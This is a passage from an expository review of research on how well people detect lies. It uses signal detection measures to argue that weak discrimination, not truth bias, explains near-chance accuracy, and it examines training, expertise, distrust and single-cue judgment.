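Everyday conversation is also the wrong comparison for many people who judge lies as part of their work. An investigator often questions people because she already has a reason to suspect them, so she may hear lies much more often than she would in ordinary talk. Her mistakes also have different consequences. Without estimates of how often she hears lies and how serious those consequences are, researchers can't use either the laboratory's even mix of lies and truths or the honesty of daily life to tell whether her threshold is too high.

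## Does truth bias explain near-chance accuracy?

Judges in lie-detection experiments are right about 54% of the time, and they call more than half of the messages true. One possible explanation for the low score is that people notice many lies but are too trusting, or too polite, to say so. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney write in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (2016) that trust in others "partly underlies poor performance on explicit lie detection tasks". If trust were the main cause, judges could do much better by accusing people more readily. Bond and DePaulo's review contains enough detail to check this.

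### How Bond and DePaulo chose the studies

Bond and DePaulo searched for every English-language report available before September 2005 that measured how accurately people distinguish lies from truths. They found 133 published and 73 unpublished documents, the oldest from 1941, in which 4,435 senders produced 6,651 messages.

They wanted to know how well people judge strangers in real time and without help, so they excluded studies that trained the judges, told them what to attend to or gave them aids such as polygraph records. They also excluded studies in which the judges knew the senders, heard only lies or only truths, or watched senders play an imaginary person. Senders and judges had to be at least 17. They left out indirect measures of lie detection, so their averages describe only people's answers to direct questions about honesty.

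In 292 of the 384 groups, judges sorted messages into lies and truths, and their average accuracy was 53.98%. Weighting each group by the precision of its result gives 53.46%. The middle half of the groups scored between 50% and 58%, and the extremes were 31% and 73%. Much of this spread is due to chance, because each group is a small sample of people. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the groups' true accuracy rates have a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. They consider chance the most plausible explanation for the occasional study that reports 70%.

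### Discrimination and bias in the average judge

Bond and DePaulo could separate accuracy on truths from accuracy on lies for 207 groups. Accuracy averaged 61.34% on truths and 47.55% on lies. The z values of the corresponding hit and false-alarm rates are −0.061 and −0.288, which give the d′ of 0.23 and the c of 0.17 mentioned earlier.

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each of the 207 groups and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. The mean is slightly above the 0.23 calculated from average rates, probably because the groups differ in their thresholds and averaging their rates before calculating d′ lowers the result. A d′ of 0.24 corresponds to an AUC of 0.57, so the average judge would pick out the lie in 57 of 100 pairs.

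Bond and DePaulo also report an effect size, d, of about 0.40, which is easy to confuse with d′. For judges who answer "lie" or "truth", d is the percentage of truths they call true minus the percentage of lies they call true, divided by a standard deviation across judges. The unit of d′ is instead the spread of the evidence from one message to another.

This makes d sensitive to the length of the test. Suppose every judge had the average rates, so that only luck made their scores differ. The two percentages would differ by 8.9 points. If each person judged 8 lies and 8 truths, the standard deviation across judges would be about 17 points and d would be 0.51. With 32 of each, the standard deviation would fall to about 9 points and d would double to 1.02, although d′ would be 0.23 in both experiments.

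Bond and DePaulo point out that a d of about 0.40 is larger than 60% of the effects in a compilation of 474 topics in social psychology, and call people's ability to detect lies nontrivial. That is a fair description of how consistently groups of judges beat guessing, but it is little help in deciding how far to rely on a single judgment. A reader who mistook 0.40 for d′ would expect unbiased judges to score 57.9%, about three and a half percentage points more than these judges did.

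### The argument from truth bias

The argument that truth bias explains the low scores has four steps:

1. Judges lean towards "truth".
2. This lean makes them miss lies that they would otherwise catch.
3. Missing those lies lowers their overall score.
4. The low score therefore hides a much better ability to tell lies from truths.

Judges lean towards "truth" (c = 0.17), which makes them miss lies. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would catch 54.5% of lies instead of 47.6%.

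When half of the messages are lies, truth bias barely lowers overall accuracy, because a judge who lowers her threshold to catch more lies also accuses more honest senders. If the average judge moved to a neutral threshold, she would gain 7.0 points on lies and lose 6.8 points on truths, so her overall score would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

Bond and DePaulo made a similar calculation with their mean d′. For a given d′, the percentage correct is highest when a judge is equally accurate on lies and truths, and the maximum is Φ(d′/2). At a d′ of 0.24, the maximum is 54.79%, and the judges scored 54.45%. Removing every group's bias, in either direction, would therefore add about a third of a percentage point. The other 45 points needed for a perfect score are lost to poor discrimination.

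The next table shows how a judge with a d′ of 0.23 would score with different thresholds if half of the messages were lies.

| Criterion, c | Truths correct | Lies correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 0.17 (observed) | 61.3% | 47.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 18.8% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 3.0% | 50.6% |

Accuracy on lies falls from 54.5% to 3.0%, but overall accuracy falls by only four points, because a judge who discriminates this poorly has very little accuracy above chance to lose from a bad threshold.

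The judges' truth bias was too small to hide good discrimination. With a d′ of 1, an unbiased judge would score 69%. For bias to lower that score to 54.45%, c would have to be about 1.8, and the judges would call 94% of the messages true. They actually called about 57% of them true.

Judges can score below 50% on lies and still do better than chance, because someone who says "lie" less than half the time would get fewer than half of the lies right by guessing. These judges called 43.1% of the messages lies. Someone who did so at random would be right about 43.1% of the lies and 56.9% of the truths, and the judges beat both figures by 4.4 points. Ten Brinke and colleagues compare both scores with 50% when they write that any accuracy above chance generally comes from the correct detection of truths, so their comparison does not show that people can detect truths but not lies.

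### Two ways the calculation could mislead

Averages might conceal strong biases that point in opposite directions. If some judges called nearly everything true and others called nearly everything a lie, their combined rates would show little bias, and d′ would come out too low. Suppose that the judges' criteria follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The d′ calculated from their combined rates is then

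combined d′ = individual d′ / √(1 + s²)

If s were 1, judges would disagree a great deal, with about a third having a criterion more than one unit from the average. A combined d′ of 0.24 would then imply an individual d′ of 0.34, and judges with neutral criteria would judge 56.7% of messages correctly. For the individual d′ to be 1, s would have to be about 4, and about seven judges in ten would then give the same answer to at least nine messages in ten.

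The calculation also assumes that the evidence for lies and the evidence for truths vary equally. If lies varied one and a half times as much as truths, judges with the observed rates could raise their score to 56.9% by choosing the best threshold. But they would have to accuse about half as many senders as they do now, so their problem would be too little truth bias. If truths varied one and a half times as much as lies, the best threshold would give a score of 58.9%, and judges would have to call three quarters of the messages lies. Unequal variance could therefore make the threshold matter more than Bond and DePaulo's figures suggest, but even in the second case, which favours the truth-bias explanation more, judges would misjudge about two messages in five.

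### What truth bias does explain

Truth bias produces the veracity effect. Differences in judges' threshold for calling a statement a lie also explain much of the variation between studies, as Bond and DePaulo argue. They found a correlation of −.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths, meaning that where judges caught more lies, they tended to misjudge more truths. Better discrimination would raise both accuracies, whereas a lower threshold raises accuracy on lies but lowers it on truths.

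The correlation also gives a rough idea of how much thresholds vary. In z units, accuracy on lies is d′/2 − c and accuracy on truths is d′/2 + c. If d′ and c vary independently from study to study, the correlation between the two accuracies is

r = [Var(d′/2) − Var(c)] / [Var(d′/2) + Var(c)]

If r is −.53, the variance of c is about 3.3 times the variance of d′/2. (Bond and DePaulo correlated percentages, but in this range percentages are nearly proportional to z values.) Their estimates of the true spread between studies give a similar ratio. After allowing for sampling error, they found a standard deviation of 8.1 points for the percentage of messages judged true and 4.5 points for the percentage judged correctly, so the first variance is 3.2 times the second.

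Groups differed widely in how readily they believed senders, but the correlation between their percentage of "truth" answers and their percentage of correct answers was only −.008. If truth bias were keeping accuracy down, the most trusting groups should have done worse than the others.

Percentage correct and d′, however, correlated at .988 across the 207 groups. Bond and DePaulo think this should reassure the many researchers who have measured lie detection in percentages. When discrimination is weak and thresholds are moderate, percentage correct is close to 50 + 20d′, so the two measures rank studies almost identically. This approximation does not hold for judges with extreme thresholds, such as judge B in the earlier example.

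A positive c also makes "lie" answers slightly more likely to be correct than "truth" answers, because people who answer "lie" less often do so on somewhat stronger evidence. In 187 groups that judged equal numbers of lies and truths, 55.8% of "lie" answers were correct, compared with 54.1% of "truth" answers.

Judges may be less responsible for this than the term "truth bias" suggests. Bond and DePaulo note that the senders were trying to appear honest and that many may have succeeded. If liars and honest senders both make a good impression, the evidence for deceit is weaker for every message, and both curves move to the left. A judge who keeps the same threshold will then have a positive c even though she has not become more trusting. A researcher cannot tell from her answers whether the threshold or the curves moved, because c measures only the distance between the threshold and the curves.

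Levine and Serota (2025), in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the even split between lies and truths in most experiments. The argument here depends on that even split, because it makes the accuracy gained on truths cancel the accuracy lost on lies. If nine messages in ten were lies, the average judge would score 49.0% and an unbiased judge with the same d′ would score 54.5%. Truth bias would then explain why the average judge scored below 50%. Both judges would still have little ability to tell lies from truths, with a d′ of 0.23.

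### Do people detect more than they say?

A judge who rates a sender's honesty on a scale does not have to call anyone a liar, so if reluctance to accuse hides an ability to detect lies, ratings should reveal it. They show no sign of a large hidden ability. Bond and DePaulo found an average d of 0.34 across 107 groups that gave ratings, compared with 0.41 for groups that answered "lie" or "truth". This difference means little because d depends on how each study measured the spread across judges. Earlier reviews of smaller sets of rating studies had seemed to show strong discrimination, with values of d between 0.86 and 1.14.

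Ten Brinke and colleagues argue that people's ability to detect lies is unconscious. Believing a lie can be dangerous, so they expect evolution to have made people sensitive to deception. Accusing someone is also risky, because it can damage a relationship and give the accuser a reputation for hasty judgments. They therefore suggest a "tipping point framework", in which people register lies unconsciously, as a kind of threat, and become aware of them mainly when being deceived would do more harm than showing distrust.

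The framework combines a claim about thresholds with a claim about evidence. If accusing someone is risky, people should require stronger evidence before doing it. That raises c, but by Bond and DePaulo's figures, correcting c would barely improve accuracy. The claim about evidence matters more. If the brain detects signs of lying that never reach awareness, people base their answers on poorer evidence than the brain has, and the d′ of those answers understates what the brain detects. Bond and DePaulo's results cannot rule this out because their analysis left out indirect measures.

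Ten Brinke and colleagues cite several studies of unconscious reactions. In one, people watched senders lie or tell the truth, then saw the senders' faces flashed too briefly to notice. They were faster to classify words such as "deception" after a liar's face and "honesty" after an honest sender's face. Other studies found that observers' skin temperature fell when they watched lies, and that people felt less comfortable after talking to a friend whom experimenters had told to lie. In the study of friends, people's explicit judgments were no better than chance.

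These results show that average reactions to lies and truths can differ, which is a much weaker finding than showing that people can sort individual lies from truths. Explicit judgments also differ from chance, and Bond and DePaulo could establish this beyond reasonable doubt because they had thousands of judges, but those judges were still wrong about 46% of the messages. In the study of friends, discomfort differed reliably between lies and truths while explicit judgments did not. This doesn't show that discomfort is the better measure, because two measures can fall on either side of statistical significance and still be about equally good at separating lies from truths. A convincing test would calculate d′ or AUC from the indirect reactions and from the same people's explicit judgments, then compare the two. Ten Brinke and colleagues describe the effects in the experiment with faces as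 modest.

They also cite experiments in which explicit judgments improved when people had less opportunity to think. Judges who believed the task was unimportant scored 60%, while judges who were promised a reward and told that lie detection was a sign of intelligence scored 46%. In another study, patients with damage to brain areas for understanding speech scored 60%, compared with 47% for healthy observers. People also did better after watching 15 seconds of video than after three minutes, and when a second task distracted them.

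Part of the advantage of both 60% scores comes from comparison groups that did worse than guessing. In the equal-variance model, a judge with a positive d′ cannot score below 50% at any threshold when half the messages are lies. The comparison scores of 46% and 47% therefore point to bad luck or misleading messages, and they exaggerate the benefit of thinking less. A score of 60% is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average in Bond and DePaulo's review, even after allowing for sampling error. An unbiased judge who scored 60% would have a d′ of about 0.5, twice the usual figure, but would still misjudge four messages in ten.

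Much of the framework was untested when ten Brinke and colleagues proposed it. Their table lists 36 predictions but cites related research for only eight. The predictions include that hunger, sleep deprivation and social exclusion will each make people better at detecting lies. People may detect lies unconsciously, but the cited studies do not show that unconscious reactions separate lies from truths better than ordinary answers do.

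### Why discrimination is weak

If truth bias explains so little of the low average, the low d′ still needs explaining. People may look for the wrong signs. In surveys around the world, people most often say that liars avoid eye contact, although gaze is not a valid sign of lying. Liars and honest people may also behave so similarly that even valid signs do little to distinguish them.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested these explanations with the lens model, a method that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying judgments based on uncertain cues. The method first measures how strongly each cue correlates with actual lying and with judges' impressions of lying. A message with fewer details is more likely to be a lie, for instance, and judges are also more likely to think so. Statistical models then combine the cues to predict which messages are lies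 and which messages judges will call lies. Leaving aside information that the measured cues miss, accuracy is a product of three correlations:

accuracy = R(lying) × G × R(judgment)

R(lying) is the correlation between actual lying and the best prediction of it from the cues. R(judgment) is the correlation between the judges' answers and the best prediction of those answers from the same cues. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. G would be low if people relied on the wrong cues, whereas R(lying) would be low if good cues were scarce, in which case even a judge who used every cue perfectly would often be wrong.

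Hartwig and Bond found a very strong match between the two sets of predictions. They also found that people's judgments do not follow their stated beliefs. Across 153 samples, judgments of deception correlated only −.15 with eye contact, but .59 with impressions of incompetence and .49 with impressions of ambivalence. They conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that lie detection is poor mainly because the cues are weak.

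This supports part of what ten Brinke and colleagues propose, since people evidently know more about lying than they can explain. But that knowledge already guides their explicit answers, so it cannot be a hidden ability that those answers don't reflect. Such an ability would have to depend on signs that researchers have not measured, or on a much better way of combining the signs they have measured.

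Computer analysis of text suggests that human judges have some room for improvement. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined the results of 3,653 classification models on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% for equal numbers of lies and truths. For an unbiased judge, this corresponds to a d′ of 1.3. They also compare estimates from earlier meta-analyses, in which single verbal cues counted by a computer gave an accuracy of about 55%, close to the human average, but an effective combination of cues could in theory reach 68%. Individual cues may therefore be weak even though the message as a whole contains considerably more information than human judges use.

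The comparison probably favours the computers. Programmers usually train these models on examples labelled as lies or truths, whereas human judges seldom get any examples. Of the reports, 42% used fake reviews, and only 12% used data in which researchers could verify which statements were lies. Models were also less accurate when researchers tested them on a dataset other than the one used for training. For offline experiments, which most resemble the studies of human judges, Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 62% (confidence interval 45% to 76%). It is therefore unclear how much usable information human judges miss in the messages that psychologists usually show them. To use that information, judges would have to weigh the evidence better, which they cannot do by changing their threshold.

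People do discriminate well when they judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and reported discrimination and bias separately. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). They were also biased towards doubt, and were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). These values of d are not on the same scale as d′ and c, and a person who shares false news may sincerely believe it. But participants could also compare each story with what they already knew about the world, which participants in most lie-detection experiments cannot do.

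## What changes the threshold and what changes discrimination

People judge strangers' lies inaccurately mainly because their discrimination is weak, so a new method will make them much more accurate only if it raises d′. Many influences psychologists have studied mainly change how often people answer "lie". Others change both discrimination and the threshold, which makes their benefits easy to misread.

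### Police officers and other professionals

Police investigators hear many lies, and some take courses in recognising them. To find out how experience and training affect judgments of deception, Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, compared 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario with 40 college students, half of whom had been trained to detect lies. Each participant watched one of two videos in which eight male suspects, four guilty and four innocent, denied committing a crime. The researchers told the investigators that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying, so the instructions gave them no reason to favour a verdict of guilty or innocent.

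Meissner and Kassin used signal detection measures to separate changes in threshold from changes in discrimination. They found that neither training nor experience affected discrimination, but both made people more likely to answer "lie". They found the same pattern when they combined earlier studies, four on experience and two on training. The investigators were also more confident than the students. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe the result as an "investigator bias" towards seeing deception, which led detectives to make more false accusations.

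The finding about discrimination is less secure than the finding about bias. The investigators gave 176 answers about guilty suspects and 176 about innocent ones, and each group of students gave 80 of each. If the answers were independent and close to evenly split, the investigators' d′ would have to differ from that of one student group by about 0.47, twice the average judge's d′, to be statistically significant. For c, a difference of about 0.23 would be enough, because c is half of a sum and its margin of error is half as large. An experiment of this size can therefore detect a moderate change in the threshold but miss a change of the same size in discrimination.

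Bond and DePaulo had more data: 46 groups containing 2,842 experts, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. They give the average share of correct answers, A, and the average share of "truth" answers, T. When half of the messages are lies, these two figures determine the two rates:

1 − F = A + T − ½

H = A − T + ½

Experts judged 54.5% of messages correctly and called 52.3% true, which converts to a d′ of 0.23 and a c of 0.06. Nonexperts judged 53.3% correctly and called 55.7% true, for a d′ of 0.17 and a c of 0.14. These conversions are approximate because some groups contributed to only one of the two averages. When Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies, the gap in accuracy shrank to half a percentage point, but the gap in "truth" answers was still close to four points.

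Comparisons are fairer when experts and other people judge the same messages. In 20 such comparisons, experts were no more accurate than the others (d = −0.03). They called 54.1% of messages true, compared with 55.7% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Professional experience has no demonstrated effect on d′. It may lower c, but the direct comparisons leave that uncertain for experts in general, many of whom have no reason to suspect the person in front of them.

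### Training people to look for lies or for truths

Training has worked better in the wider literature than it did in Meissner and Kassin's study. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained judges. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations of the judges' scores, the same unit as Bond and DePaulo's d. A typical judge in these studies assessed about 20 messages, so luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An effect of 0.33 is therefore roughly 4 points, enough to raise a judge from 54% to 58% and her d′ from about 0.2 to 0.4.

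Only 11 of the studies reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. Training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations, but its effect on truths, 0.06, was not distinguishable from zero. Trained judges caught more lies without making noticeably more false accusations, so on average their discrimination improved and their threshold for calling a statement a lie fell.

The effect of training depended heavily on which signs it taught. Most courses teach signs of lying, such as particular movements or changes in the voice. A few teach signs of truth, mainly features of the account such as many details, a logical structure, reported conversations, and admissions that the speaker has forgotten something. In the six studies that taught signs of lying, accuracy rose by 0.55 standard deviations on lies and fell by 0.05 on truths. In the four that taught signs of truth, it rose by 0.25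 on lies and by 0.78 on truths.

The next table applies these effects to Bond and DePaulo's average judge. It assumes that each person judges ten lies and ten truths and that people's scores differ only by chance, so the figures for trained judges are rough.

| Training | Lies correct | Truths correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 61% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Signs of lying | 56% | 61% | 0.4 | 0.05 |
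| Signs of truth | 51% | 73% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both kinds of training raise d′ in this calculation, but they move c in opposite directions. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on lies would conclude that teaching signs of lying worked better, although teaching signs of truth produced the larger gain in discrimination.

That advantage may have arisen mostly because judges attended to better evidence, rather than because they looked for signs of truth. Every course on signs of truth taught verbal content, whereas most courses on signs of lying dealt with behaviour and voice. Across all 30 studies, training in verbal content had an effect of 0.65, compared with 0.28 for behaviour and voice and 0.19 for only telling judges whether each answer was right. Most of the studies on signs of truth also came from one research group, led by Siegfried Sporer, who co-wrote the meta-analysis.

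Hauch and colleagues found that the effect of training on overall accuracy ranged from −0.67 to 1.42 across studies, far more variation than chance would produce. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average. Published studies reported larger gains than unpublished ones, 0.37 compared with 0.20, which suggests that published results somewhat overstate the benefit of training.

The most negative result came from the experiment that supplied Meissner and Kassin's videos. Its trainers taught the Reid technique, an interrogation method that includes reading suspects' behaviour. Kassin and colleagues report that trained observers became less accurate but more confident, so confidence can't replace a measure of discrimination.

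### Sound, motivation and conversation

Properties of the message and the setting also affect both measures. The table below shows d′ and c for more of Bond and DePaulo's averages, calculated in the same way as for experts.

| Condition | "Truth" answers | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 52.2% | 50.5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Video with sound | 56.3% | 54.0% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
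| Senders with no special motivation | 57.2% | 53.4% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Motivated senders | 53.4% | 53.9% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Judge is talking with the sender | 65.3% | 52.3% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Judge watches the sender talk with someone else | 55.5% | 54.1% | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Without sound, judges could barely discriminate lies from truths, and they believed fewer senders. Experiments that varied the medium directly support both results. In 58 comparisons, judges discriminated better when video had sound than when it did not (d = 0.44). They did about as well with sound alone or a written transcript as with sound and picture together, so most of the usable information seems to lie in what people say. However, transcripts changed the threshold, making readers less inclined to believe a message than people who watched and heard it.

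Judges are less likely to believe people they see on silent video. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a popular image of the liar as visibly tormented, someone who fidgets, looks ashamed and can't meet anyone's eye. Judges who can only watch have little else to go on. Many honest people also look uncomfortable, so this image makes judges more suspicious without helping them tell who is lying.

The same idea can explain the effect of motivation. Senders with a reason to want to be believed may look anxious whether or not they are lying. In silent video, judges believed 54.4% of unmotivated senders but 46.8% of motivated ones. When judges could only hear the senders, motivation did not reliably affect how often they believed them.

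Anxious senders would move both curves to the right, so the measured c could fall by half, as it does in the table, even if the judges' threshold stayed the same. But some of the fall may come from other differences between the studies. After Bond and DePaulo adjusted for these, judges believed motivated senders about 1.5 percentage points less often than unmotivated ones, compared with 3.8 before the adjustment.

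Motivating senders may also make their lies slightly easier to detect. DePaulo had predicted this, on the theory that people who try hard to control their behaviour give themselves away. In the 20 studies that varied motivation experimentally, judges discriminated somewhat better when senders were motivated (d = 0.17). Comparisons between studies show almost no such difference, but the experiments deserve more weight because they hold the rest of the procedure constant.

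Conversation mainly shifts the threshold. People who judged someone they were talking to answered "truth" 65% of the time, the highest figure in the table. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to imply that a conversation partner is a liar. In experiments that compared partners with onlookers, partners again believed senders more than onlookers did, but the two groups did not differ reliably in discrimination. The lower d′ for partners in the table may therefore reflect other differences between the studies, and it is based on few groups.

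There is better evidence that previous exposure to the sender raises discrimination. In 21 experimental comparisons, people who had already seen the sender judged 55.9% of messages correctly, compared with 52.3% for people who had not. If both groups had neutral thresholds, their d′ values would be 0.30 and 0.11. Knowing how someone normally speaks and behaves presumably makes departures easier to notice. The accuracy gap between studies with and without exposure was only about one percentage point, and people in the studies with exposure also answered "truth" more often.

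### Suspicion and distrust

Levine and Steve McCornack found in 1990 that warning judges that someone may be lying reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it. Levine argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) that suspicion makes people more accurate on lies and less accurate on truths, and that the gains and losses average out.

A lower c alone would have this effect. If suspicion moved the average judge's c from 0.17 to −0.17, she would correctly judge 61% of lies and 48% of truths, instead of 48% of lies and 61% of truths. Her overall accuracy on an equal mix of lies and truths would stay the same.

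Mariëlle Stel and colleagues reported a different result in 2020. They had some participants squint to induce distrust and others widen their eyes to induce trust. Participants then judged senders from nonverbal behaviour alone. Those in the trust condition rated liars as more deceitful than honest senders (d = 1.07), while those in the distrust condition rated honest senders as more deceitful than liars (d = −0.89 in one study and −2.09 in another). Stel and colleagues proposed that distrust makes people think more deliberately and rely on false beliefs about how liars behave.

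Changing the threshold cannot produce this reversal. A judge who consistently rates truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars has a negative d′, which means that honest messages give her stronger evidence of deceit than lies do. The dispute is therefore about how this could happen.

Levine objects that the false beliefs concern cues such as gaze, blinking and posture, which have almost no connection with lying. A judge who relied on them would be guessing, so her d′ would be near zero. A d′ well below zero requires either a cue that points strongly in the wrong direction or a set of senders in which the liars happen to seem honest and the honest people seem dishonest. He thinks small samples of senders often produce such odd results, and he doubts that the finding is robust.

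Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, reply that Levine's evidence concerns suspicion, not distrust. A suspicious person is unsure of someone's motives, whereas a distrustful person expects them to be bad. All their participants knew they would be judging honesty, so suspicion was the same in both conditions. They also point out that one of the cues does mislead, because people associate lying with more hand movement but liars tend to move their hands less. In their data, reliance on false beliefs explained only part of the effect of distrust, and they accept that something they did not measure may have contributed.

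Hand movements could account for only a small part of such a large reversal. Hauch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sporer and Schwandt in which liars moved their hands and fingers 0.38 standard deviations less than honest people. A judge who relied only on these movements, and took more movement as a sign of lying, would have a d′ of −0.38 and, with a neutral threshold, an accuracy of about 42%. Only 27.8% of the participants mentioned hand movements. If all of them judged in this way and everyone else guessed, the group would be right 48% of the time.

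Studies that deliberately taught people false cues or gave them false feedback also favour Levine on this point. Hauch and colleagues found five such studies, whose average effect on accuracy was indistinguishable from zero. Both sides cite the 2005 experiments by Levine and others, Levine as evidence that false cues do not push accuracy below chance, and Stel and van Dijk as a case in which accuracy did fall below chance.

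Levine's suggestion about unusual senders is incomplete. If both conditions used the same senders, they cannot have misled everyone, because participants in the trust condition distinguished the liars from the truth-tellers well. He would still need to explain why the senders misled only the people who squinted. The usual effect of suspicion, a lower c with little change in d′, fits the rest of the evidence better than a reversal does. A replication with many more senders would show whether distrust is a real exception.

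### Judging by detail alone

Judges can also improve their discrimination by relying on one good cue and ignoring the rest. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) report nine studies in which people assessed handwritten statements, transcripts, videotaped interviews or live interviews. Participants performed at chance level when they were free to use any cue, but could consistently distinguish lies from truths when instructed to rely only on how detailed the account was.

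Using less information can help because worthless cues add noise. Suppose that honest accounts are more detailed than lies by 0.30 standard deviations, the average that DePaulo and colleagues found in a 2003 meta-analysis. A judge who relies on detail alone then has a d′ of 0.30. If she adds k unrelated cues that have nothing to do with lying and gives them all equal weight, the average difference between lies and truths stays the same, but the spread of her evidence grows:

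d′ = 0.30 / √(1 + k)

With three worthless cues, her d′ falls to 0.15, and her best possible score when half of the accounts are lies falls from 56% to 53%. Ideally she would give the worthless cues no weight, but she can't do that if she doesn't know which ones they are. If she is told to attend only to detail, she can ignore them without having to know.

Whether one good cue beats several good cues is less clear. In Study 8, some participants judged transcripts by detail alone, while others used detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) reports that the original analysis gave accuracies of 58.9% for detail alone and 54.3% for all four cues. With neutral thresholds, these correspond to d′ values of 0.45 and 0.21.

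If half of the transcripts were lies, a better threshold could not explain a gain of this size, since 54.3% is already about the most that a judge with a d′ of 0.21 can score. But the statistical evidence that the single cue helped was weak, because the results were only about two and a half times as likely if it helped as if it made no difference.

Zickfeld and Elbæk reanalysed the data and could not confirm the effect in Study 8. They did confirm the result of Study 9, which also tested an instruction to use a single cue, and the result remained when they allowed for differences between participants and between statements. Their reanalysis supports part of the original claim, but it is not independent evidence, as a new experiment would be.

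Extra effort does not seem to explain the benefit of judging a single feature. In the first study, some participants judged how verifiable the statements were, and others judged whether they were deceptive. Verschuere and colleagues report almost identical motivation ratings for the two groups (66.9 and 66.3). The instruction also worked as intended, since participants who judged verifiability named more than twice as many verifiability cues as the others.

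Even with a d′ of 0.45, a judge would be wrong about four accounts in ten. Hartwig and Bond argue that making liars and honest people behave more differently is a more promising way to improve lie detection than teaching judges which cues are valid. An interviewer might increase the difference by asking questions that are easy to answer honestly but hard to answer with a lie. A judge who can check an account against known facts no longer depends on the speaker's manner. Levine notes that people who can assess motives, check claims and draw on what they already know detect lies much better than the usual experiments suggest.

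### How to check a claimed improvement

Suppose a training company announces that its students catch 65% of lies, while untrained people catch 48%. The students could discriminate much better than untrained people, equally well or not at all, depending on how often they accuse honest senders.

| Students | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct (half lies) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 39% | 54% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
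| After: false alarms unchanged | 65% | 39% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| After: false alarms rise to 56% | 65% | 56% | 54% | 0.23 | −0.27 |
| After: false alarms rise to 65% | 65% | 65% | 50% | 0.00 | −0.39 |

A higher hit rate alone does not show that discrimination has improved. If hits rise while false alarms stay the same or fall, discrimination has improved, at least under the equal-variance model. If both rise, the reader has to calculate d′ before and after the change. Similarly, a claim that a method protects honest people by reducing false accusations has to be checked against the hit rate.

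If an advertiser gives only the overall score on an even mix of lies and truths, readers can still calculate a minimum d′. The score cannot exceed Φ(d′/2), so d′ must be at least twice the z value of the score. A score of 63%, for example, implies a d′ of at least 0.66, whatever the threshold. This reasoning fails with an uneven mix, because students who heard mostly lies could raise their score just by becoming more suspicious.

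Trained and untrained judges should also assess the same messages, because switching from silent video to video with sound, or from one set of senders to another, can alter both measures even if the training has no effect. If the answers are independent, each group must judge about 475 lies and 475 truths for an increase in d′ from 0.23 to 0.46 to exceed twice its standard error.

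## Differences between judges and between the people they judge

The average d′ of 0.23 and c of 0.17 combine many judges' answers about many senders. A judge may say "lie" because she accuses people readily, because the sender always looks shifty, or because he told this particular story badly. Judges, senders and individual messages all vary, and how much each varies determines whether it is worth looking for people gifted at detecting lies and how far a result from one set of recordings applies to another.

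### Judges differ more in bias than in ability

Judges of equal ability get different scores by chance. If a judge with a true accuracy of p assesses n messages, her score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In a typical experiment, with 16 messages and an accuracy of 54%, that is 12.5 percentage points. About one in 41 such judges would get at least 13 of the 16 messages right and appear unusually good at detecting lies, but her expected score on 16 new messages would still be 54%.

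Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, estimated how much of the variance in judges' scores came from measurement error and subtracted it. The remainder is the spread of scores that judges would get on an infinitely long test. The analysis covered 247 samples, with 19,801 judges and 2,945 senders. The standard deviation of judges' true accuracy was less than one percentage point, or about 0.05 in d′. The best individual scores were no higher than luck would produce. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people than in accuracy.

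Bower's *Lie defectives* reports that the psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan disputes the view that gifted lie detectors are a product of luck. She argues that researchers will find real differences if they "pick [their] subjects appropriately". She and Paul Ekman found that a minority of psychotherapists were good at spotting lies about feelings, and that some police officers were good at spotting lies about crimes. A small group like this could go unnoticed in an average over thousands of judges. But selecting the highest scorers also selects the luckiest, so the claim needs a second test in which the same people judge new senders.

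*The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022) reanalysed data from an experiment that shows the same contrast between ability and bias. Fifty people each answered eight short questions, on topics such as their favourite holiday destination, lying in four answers and telling the truth in four. Each person judged everyone else's answers, which produced 19,348 usable judgments. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points.

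| | Accuracy | Share of "truth" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Between judges | 3 | 9 |
| Between senders | 8 | 8 |

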